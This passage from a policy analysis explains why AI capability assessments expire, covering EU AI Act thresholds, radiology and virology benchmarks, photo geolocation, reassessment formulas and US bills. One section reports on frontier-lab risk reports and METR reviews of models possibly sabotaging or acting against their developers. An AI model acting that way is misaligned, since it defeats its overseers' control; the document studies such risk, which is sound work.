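The amendments also clarify a grace period for systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a given type and model before the rules start, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A scan-reading device first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment under the AI Act, although medical-device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

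This exemption rewards providers for leaving a design unchanged. That protects buyers from untested changes, but it also gives providers a reason to delay improvements that would make the whole Act apply. An unchanged version number on such a device doesn't prove that anyone has checked the device against the current rules.

Another amendment makes it easier to reassess a system after someone else has changed it. If a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, describe the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

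### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The Act puts some general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, in a stricter class called "systemic risk". Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators may establish with technical tools that include benchmarks. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a fixed threshold that the 2026 amendments left unchanged.

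The same amount of training computation produces a more capable model each year. On MMMU, Qwen3-VL 4B, a small model from 2025, slightly outscored GPT-4o, a leading model from May 2024. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 4 billion parameters would need more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the regulatory threshold. The Qwen team describes joint training on images and text that used about 2.1 trillion. That figure excludes the language model's earlier training on text, and larger models may also have been used to train it. Even so, a model of this size can match a 2024 leader on an image exam while staying far below the threshold.

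A computation threshold set in 2024 therefore can't serve for long as a measure of what models can do with images. This result doesn't make Qwen3-VL 4B a systemic risk, though, because exam questions with figures don't test for serious harm.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition has a different weakness, because the standard rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that met it in 2024 may be well below it in 2026, although it can do as much harm as before. A relative standard helps regulators decide which models to examine first, but it can't show that an older model has become safe.

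The European Commission can correct for both problems by placing a single model in the stricter class. The Commission's *Recital 111* describes this as an overall judgement based on the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists these criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output. They also include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and people use it.

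Annex XIII allows the Commission to consider images and tools, which the computation threshold does not cover, but it specifies no benchmark, pass mark or date for repeating the evaluation. The Commission can also revise the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. That period is almost as long as the typical record on Epoch's general index lasted between early 2024 and mid-2026, and it does not include the time for drafting.

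*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission, proposes applying principal components analysis to benchmark scores. This method finds a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Evaluators would then use the resulting measure to identify models with high-impact capabilities.

This is less fragile than relying on one test, but the result still depends on which benchmarks are included. If only a few involve images, as on Epoch's index, a model could become much better at reading scans without its overall score changing much. Saturated benchmarks would also add little information, because the leading models all score the same on them. The Commission would have to replace some benchmarks regularly and link the new measure to the old one.

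### Radiology's Last Exam

Many hospitals might want to rely on claims about how well AI models read medical images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general chatbots could diagnose difficult scans. Two experienced radiologists chose 50 cases submitted by colleagues at several institutions: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case had to have a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. A reverse image search found no copies in public datasets.

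Four radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave one diagnosis per case. The testers used the models' ordinary web interfaces in August 2025, with reasoning switched on, and ran every case three times. Graders who didn't know the source of an answer gave one point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct diagnosis.

| Group | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
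| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The trainees' overall score of 45% is less certain than its interval suggests, because it is inconsistent with their scores by type of image. Datta and colleagues report that the trainees got 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. These are all above 45%, and their average weighted by number of cases is 56%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 30%, which matches its reported overall score.

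A hospital could reasonably have concluded in August 2025 that chatbots were worse than trainees at hard scans. All five models now have successors, so these scores are a starting point and no longer describe the frontier. To see how long such a conclusion might last, an assessor can compare the gaps with rates of progress on other image tests. The table uses the latest MMMU rate, 0.59 in log-odds a year, and the faster rate for clock reading, 1.48:

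| Human score to match | Gap from GPT-5 in log-odds | Time at MMMU's rate | Time at clock reading's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees, 45% | 0.65 | 13 months | 5 months |
| Trainees, 56% | 1.09 | 22 months | 9 months |
| Radiologists, 83% | 2.43 | 49 months | 20 months |

These times show that "worse than a trainee" could have stopped being true within months, while "worse than a radiologist" had a much wider margin. A policy that depends on the first claim therefore needs checking sooner than one that depends on the second. The times aren't forecasts, because diagnosis may not improve at the same rate as either test.

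Datta and colleagues also chose cases harder than ordinary work, to separate experts from beginners, so 30% isn't GPT-5's accuracy on routine scans. With 50 cases, the seven-point difference between o3 and GPT-5 amounts to three or four cases. A hospital that wants to follow progress would need more cases and should keep them private.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test measures practical knowledge of laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments. This knowledge could help legitimate researchers or someone planning harm, so a low score can reassure a safety assessor. Because the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, a high score indicates relevant knowledge but doesn't show that a model could guide someone through a whole attack.

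The test illustrates how an assessment can miss visual ability entirely. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. Beam's developers used only the other 107, on which human experts scored 21.1%. The developers report that Beam is among the highest-scoring models, but caution that this result doesn't apply to the full test.

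That caution matters because the missing questions make up 62% of the test. If a model gets 40% of the text questions right, its score on the full test could be anywhere from 15% to 77%, depending on how it does on the questions with images. If its developer later adds an image encoder, or a user connects it to a separate model that describes pictures, the original assessment provides almost no evidence about the combined system.

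The human score is also a poor safety margin. Experts scored 21.1%, or about 23 of the 107 text questions, so a model can match them while getting nearly four in five wrong. A modest gain could make a finding that a model is "below expert level" on this test out of date. An assessor can't reuse 21.1% as the expert score for the image questions, which may be easier or harder for people.

### Locating photographs

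Removing GPS coordinates from a photograph used to hide its location from most viewers. But models have become better at working out the location from what the photograph shows, such as road markings, plants, buildings and the language on signs.

In Bolya and colleagues' tests of contrastive models, accuracy at naming the country rose from 37.9% for a 2023 model to 57.6% for a 2025 model. The best zero-shot score on ImageNet, the standard test, barely changed over the same period, so an assessor who tracked only ImageNet would have missed the improvement.

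General capability can be just as misleading for generative models. Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models did better on the photo-location test GeoBench than their overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse. Someone judging the privacy risk of a photo archive therefore has to test the models that are best at locating photos, even if other models rank higher overall.

Naming the country is still a coarse measure, and it reveals little about the risk to someone hiding from a violent former partner in the same city. For that risk, the assessor should measure how often a model places a photograph within, say, one kilometre of where it was taken, and have skilled people locate the same photographs for comparison. The test should also let the model zoom in and search the web, since a real user could let it do both.

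A later assessment may come too late for pictures that are already public. If an archive published them in 2021 and a model can locate them in 2026, the archive can't remove the copies by taking the pictures down. For irreversible decisions, the assessor has to consider what models may be able to do for as long as the pictures will be available.

### Risk findings that rest on limited capability

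The same problem affects judgements about the most capable AI systems in general. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models deployed in summer 2025 might act against their developers' intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. They judged it very low but not fully negligible. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that the risk from its models as of July 2026 was low. One limitation it listed was that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

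Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the newer finding in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or to training meant to keep models' aims in line with people's. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as fairly lightweight.

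How long a low risk rating stays accurate depends on why it was low. Suppose a disaster happens only if a model is capable of causing it, attempts it and gets past the safeguards. With invented chances of 1%, 10% and 50%, each given the ones before, the overall chance is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable and nothing else changes, the overall chance rises to 2.5%, which is 50 times as high. A rating that was low because of strong safeguards would change less, provided the safeguards also worked against the more capable model.

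Computer use is a visual example. An assessor could have argued that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, posed little danger at a computer because it completed just over a third of OSWorld-Verified tasks. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, completed 86%. The statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still true, but it can't justify approving a successor.

Tests can also stop showing the limits of a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit to its abilities from these tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

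By November, even the classification of the July models was in doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from these models had been low. But METR, which had much more access to internal data for this review, thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. An assessment that finds low risk should therefore list the abilities the model is assumed to lack, so later assessors can check whether each assumption still holds.

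### When an old assessment still holds

Many approved products are much simpler than a frontier model. One example is a device that looks for one kind of fracture on X-rays, with fixed parameters and no outside tools. The release of a new chatbot doesn't make it less accurate. It also doesn't matter if every competing device passes the same test, because the regulator only has to know whether this one meets the minimum. Repeating the whole assessment of such a device each time frontier models improve would cost money and reveal very little.

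The images a device receives can change while the device stays the same. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that leading biomedical vision-language models are highly sensitive to differences between scanners, imaging procedures and institutions. A hospital that buys a new scanner may therefore need to recheck a locked device. It should also confirm that the device is locked, since software that sends images to a supplier's server can change without a visible update.

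Progress on benchmarks may also not carry over to clinical use. D'Cunha and colleagues built a test from 410 biomedical datasets, covering 35 kinds of image from chest X-rays to microscopy. They left out datasets that developers often use to train medical models. They compared 21 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found high error rates on every kind of task, especially marking where an object is.

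High scores on older medical tests can hide these weaknesses, partly because developers train models on similar or identical material. In the Mirage study, models kept most of their accuracy on medical questions even without the images, which is another reason to be cautious about high scores. A hospital should therefore treat a newer model's better score as a reason to test that model on the hospital's own scans, not as enough reason on its own to lift a restriction.

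The trade-off in retesting is different when assessors have found a model too weak to be dangerous. Retesting after a benchmark gain wastes one round of testing if the gain does not carry over to real tasks, but if it does carry over and nobody checks, people remain exposed to a risk they think has been ruled out.

Stable rules are useful because companies have to know what they must prove before they spend money proving it, and test laboratories need time to prepare. The European Union delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. Changing the required tests every few months would make such delays more likely and make it hard to compare products approved a year apart.

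Lawmakers can keep a rule stable without tying it to a fixed test. The new EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent doesn't specify a benchmark. It applies to systems built for that purpose and to those that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images without adequate safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, measure adequacy against the current state of the art. As image generators and safeguards improve, providers have to do more to comply, even though the text of the ban doesn't change. This leaves them less certain of compliance, because safeguards that are adequate when a product goes on sale may not be a year later.

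## Setting the date and the triggers for a new assessment

Giving each assessment an expiry date lets an assessor keep a rule stable without relying on results whose evidence is out of date. Certain events, such as the release of a new model, can bring that date forward.

An expiry date matters most when a conclusion depends on something models can't yet do, and least for a fixed device such as a fracture detector.

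### Calculating the date

The assessor needs four pieces of information:

1. The ability that the conclusion depends on, and whether it concerns one supplier's model or any model that people can get.
2. The critical score, at which the conclusion would change. The assessor should work it out from the possible harm, before looking at the trend.
3. The growth rate on the most similar test available, in log-odds a year, with its range.
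4. The time a new assessment takes, including the time needed to act on the result.

Suppose that a public agency uses picture puzzles to keep automated programs out of its appointment system. The best model solves 40% of the puzzles. The agency calculates that at 70%, programs would take more appointments than its staff could win back. The time left before a new assessment has to start is:

$$T=\frac{1}{r}\left(\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)-L$$

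Here p₀ is the current score, p_c is the critical score, r is the growth rate and L is the time the assessment takes. The log-odds are −0.41 at 40% and 0.85 at 70%, so the margin is 1.25 (subtracted before rounding). If the log-odds rise by 0.8 a year, close to the rate for the whole MMMU series, the score goes from 40% to 70% in about 19 months. At 2.0 a year, close to the rate on OSWorld, this takes about 7.5 months.

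If a new assessment takes four months, the agency has to start it after about 15 months at the slower rate and 3.5 months at the faster one. The agency should use the earlier date unless it has good evidence that its puzzles resemble the test with the slower rate.

The period between assessments starts on the day of the test. If the agency takes six months to approve the result, only six weeks of the shorter period remain.

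The current score also has a margin of error. With 200 puzzles, a score of 40% has a 95% interval that reaches almost 47%. If the true score is that high, the critical score is less than 15 months away at the slower rate and less than six at the faster one. An assessor can therefore rely on the result of a small test for less time.

### When a new generation breaks the estimate

The formula assumes smooth growth, but models improve in steps. In May 2025, the best single model on OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 41.4% of the tasks, up from 35.6% in February. The growth rate between those two records is about 1.0 a year. At that rate, the best score would reach 70% about 14 months later, in July 2026. An assessor who allowed four months for testing would have started in March 2026. By then, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 72.1%.

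Most of the error came from one step. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the record to 62.9%, a gain of 0.88 in log-odds. Allowing four months for testing leaves room for a gain of only 0.27 at the slower rate in the puzzle example and 0.67 at the faster one. A safer rule is to start the new assessment while the remaining margin is still as large as the biggest step seen on a similar test:

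| | Growth of 0.8 a year | Growth of 2.0 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best model reaches 70% | 18.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Start, allowing four months for testing | 14.8 months | 3.5 months |
| Start, keeping 0.88 in reserve | 5.7 months | 2.3 months |

A reserve of 0.88 means starting the assessment when the best model reaches a score of 49%, whatever the date. The assessor in May 2025 couldn't have known about the September step, so anyone with a short series should use the largest step from a longer series.

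A reserve of this size may still be too small, because improvements can come close together. Three OSWorld records between March and June 2026 raised the best score from 62.9% to 86.0%, a gain of 1.29 in log-odds, which is more than the agency's whole margin. The agency therefore also needs a precaution it can apply immediately, such as asking callers to confirm appointments by phone.

Steps can be even larger when an assessment covers one supplier's models instead of the frontier. On ClockBench, the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was 1.76, more than any sensible reserve would cover. A buyer whose supplier replaces the model should therefore test the new version before switching to it.

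### Rules that already renew an assessment

Several existing rules require new tests, though none of them uses an expiry calculation of this kind:

| Rule | What starts a new test | Who runs it | Gap for image abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| US change control plans for medical devices | A change that the manufacturer planned | The manufacturer, under a protocol that the regulator has authorised | A hospital's new scanner starts no test unless the plan covers it |
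| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Trigger points the developer sets, a new model, a significant update, or signs that the old assessment is wrong | The developer, in most cases with outside evaluators | The four risks it names don't include misreading scans or locating people from photographs |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | Growth in training computation, or months of further training | Mainly the developer | A small added image encoder or a zoom tool barely changes either measure |

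#### Change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-based medical devices get changes approved in advance. *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that manufacturers then don't need a separate authorisation for each significant change. They describe the changes in a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

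For example, the maker of a fracture detector might plan to retrain it for two more brands of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it without a new application. A change outside the plan, such as also detecting tumours, could still require one. According to Mondaq, which publishes legal summaries, the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new application.

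The main strength of such a plan is that the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before seeing the result. But the plan has no expiry date, so if the manufacturer never changes the device, the plan never requires a new test, even if the hospital's images no longer resemble those in the original test. The manufacturer has to detect that change in the images through its ordinary monitoring of devices in use.

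#### The EU code of practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers models that the AI Act classes as having "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to meet their duties under the Act.

Under the code, developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They complete a full risk assessment before releasing the model and again before updating its Model Report, the document that explains to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the full process also applies before a significant update. Developers choose the trigger points and can define them by time, training computation, stage of development or access to new tools.

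Developers must also assess their overall safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they doubt it, according to the law firm BCLP. In a year, a score of 40% would rise to about 60% at a growth rate of 0.8, but to 83% at 2.0. Yearly checks would therefore be frequent enough for the agency's puzzles at the slower rate, but far too infrequent at the faster one.

The rules for Model Reports are stricter. A developer must update the report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example in the code is a development that undermines the validity of earlier evaluations, and the saturation of a benchmark could count as one. For its most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and tools are unchanged or another exception applies.

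The code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Image abilities matter under the code when they increase one of these risks, for instance by helping someone troubleshoot a laboratory experiment from photographs. A developer whose model suddenly became much better at locating people from their holiday pictures would have to retest that ability only if the developer had identified it as a further systemic risk.

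#### Developers' safety frameworks

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a consensus is emerging on regulating frontier AI through published safety frameworks. The early frameworks set numerical triggers based on "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests at every doubling. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the triggers at a fourfold increase or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. All three companies have since revised these documents.

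If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would double in 3.6 months, quadruple in 7.2 months and increase sixfold in 9.3 months. One advantage of a compute trigger over a fixed date is that it is reached sooner when training speeds up.

A trigger based on training computation works badly for vision, however. Lee and colleagues, for example, gave a very large language model the ability to process images by training only a small connector. Adding vision this way takes a small fraction of the computation needed to train the language model, far too little to reach a fourfold trigger. A tool that lets a model crop and enlarge pictures needs no training. An assessor should therefore also test a model whenever it gains a new type of input or a new tool that works on images.

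### The US bills of late 2026

Members of the US Congress have proposed making some evaluations compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December 2026, none of which is law.

| Bill | Status | Requirement | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Sponsored by Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
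| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, on 3 December | Approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties | Tests against government standards before internal or public use | Government evaluators inside the companies |

All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. A Senate draft from September would have overridden state laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

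The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version of Trahan's bill, has the most detailed triggers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer would have to publish a report before or when it releases a new model, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it significantly changes how the developer deploys the model, such as by adding a feature, and requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

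A licensed outside organisation would report at least every six months on whether each of the largest developers had adequate safeguards. To get a licence, the organisation would have to explain how its benchmarks would keep pace with new models. It would lose the licence if technical change made its methods obsolete. Few rules attach a legal penalty to using an outdated test.

Other clauses would make the July version less useful for image abilities. The developer's report has to list the kinds of output a model produces but not the kinds of input it accepts, so a model that began to accept photographs but still answered in text would have the same entry as before. The regulator would review the computation threshold at least every two years but could only raise it, even though developers can reach the same ability with less computation each year.

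The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, a score of 40% would rise to 69% at a growth rate of 0.8, or to 93% at 2.0. If the drafters chose a test now, models could saturate it before its first official use.

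None of the bills is close to passing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

Until a law passes, US testing depends largely on voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An executive order in June added a 30-day review window. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a model. The window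 is long enough for a short test but not for a four-month assessment.

In December, six companies agreed on dates for commitments they had made in a White House accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the hiring deadline long before anyone had checked a model.

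### Cost, certainty and the number of evaluators

If full assessments were frequent, there would soon be too few people able to carry them out. Suppose an agency oversees 20 approvals like the one for the picture puzzles. If it allowed four months for testing, it would have to start about 16 assessments a year at the slower growth rate and 69 at the faster one. At the faster rate, each product's second assessment would have to begin before its first had finished.

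The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar point about a proposed framework for pre-release testing. The requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The framework relies on private assessors, but the institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers. That argument is weaker for ordinary products such as invoice readers, which have many more suppliers.

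Because evaluators are scarce, it is also important to decide in advance what happens if a review isn't finished by the expiry date. Ending the approval automatically can force a safe product off the market, while extending it until someone completes the review can make a temporary approval permanent. A better default is to let the product stay in use under a restriction named in the original approval, such as having a person confirm each result.

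Companies also need to know what to expect. Third Way, a think tank, argues that unpredictable and arbitrary responses slow innovation and undermine public trust. It cites export restrictions that the US government placed on an Anthropic model and then lifted without explaining its decision. It concludes that pre-release reviews should be mandatory and predictable.

Expiry dates fit that aim if the regulator publishes the critical score, the growth rate, the reserve and the triggers along with the approval. The company then knows when the next assessment is due and which results would bring it forward. A rival's progress can still shorten the company's approval. The company can fairly object to this if its product's safety depends only on the product's own performance, but the objection is much weaker if the approval depends on no company's model being able to do a particular task.

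A rough calculation can show whether a full assessment is worth its cost. Suppose it costs $100,000 and relying on a wrong approval costs $50,000 a month. If the chance that the conclusion has changed is 10%, and the error would go unnoticed for a year, the expected loss is $60,000, so waiting is cheaper. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is $180,000 and the assessment is worth paying for. This calculation doesn't work for harm that nobody can undo, such as revealing where someone is hiding. In those cases, the assessor should choose the earliest plausible date.

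### A monitoring plan

A cheap test can tell the assessor which of those two situations applies. At an assumed $1 an item, running 200 items costs $200, compared with thousands of dollars to run a leading model through OSWorld 2.0. For the agency with the picture puzzles, a plan could look like this:

| | Short test | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| When | Within a week of each new leading model or image tool, and at least once a month | On the expiry date, or when the short test raises a confirmed alarm |
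| Content | 200 private puzzles with a fixed harness, and the same puzzles without the images | New puzzles, human scores, image swaps, several harnesses and attempts by skilled attackers |
| Who | The agency's own staff | Independent evaluators |
| Time | One or two days | Four months |
| Result | Carry on, or repeat with new puzzles | A new decision, critical score and expiry date |

The alarm has to allow for chance. The agency wants to start a full assessment when the best model's true score reaches 49%, but on 200 puzzles such a model would score below 49% about half the time. An alarm set at 45% would catch almost nine in ten of these models, but it would also go off for about one in twelve models whose true score is still 40%. A false alarm does little harm, because the first response is to run another 200 puzzles.

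If the second run confirms the alarm, the agency should begin the full assessment. If the score is already close to 70%, it should also introduce phone confirmation that week rather than wait four months for the final result. The agency should replace some of the private puzzles regularly and keep the rest as anchors. After each new record, it should recalculate the growth rate and the largest step, and bring the expiry date forward if either has increased.
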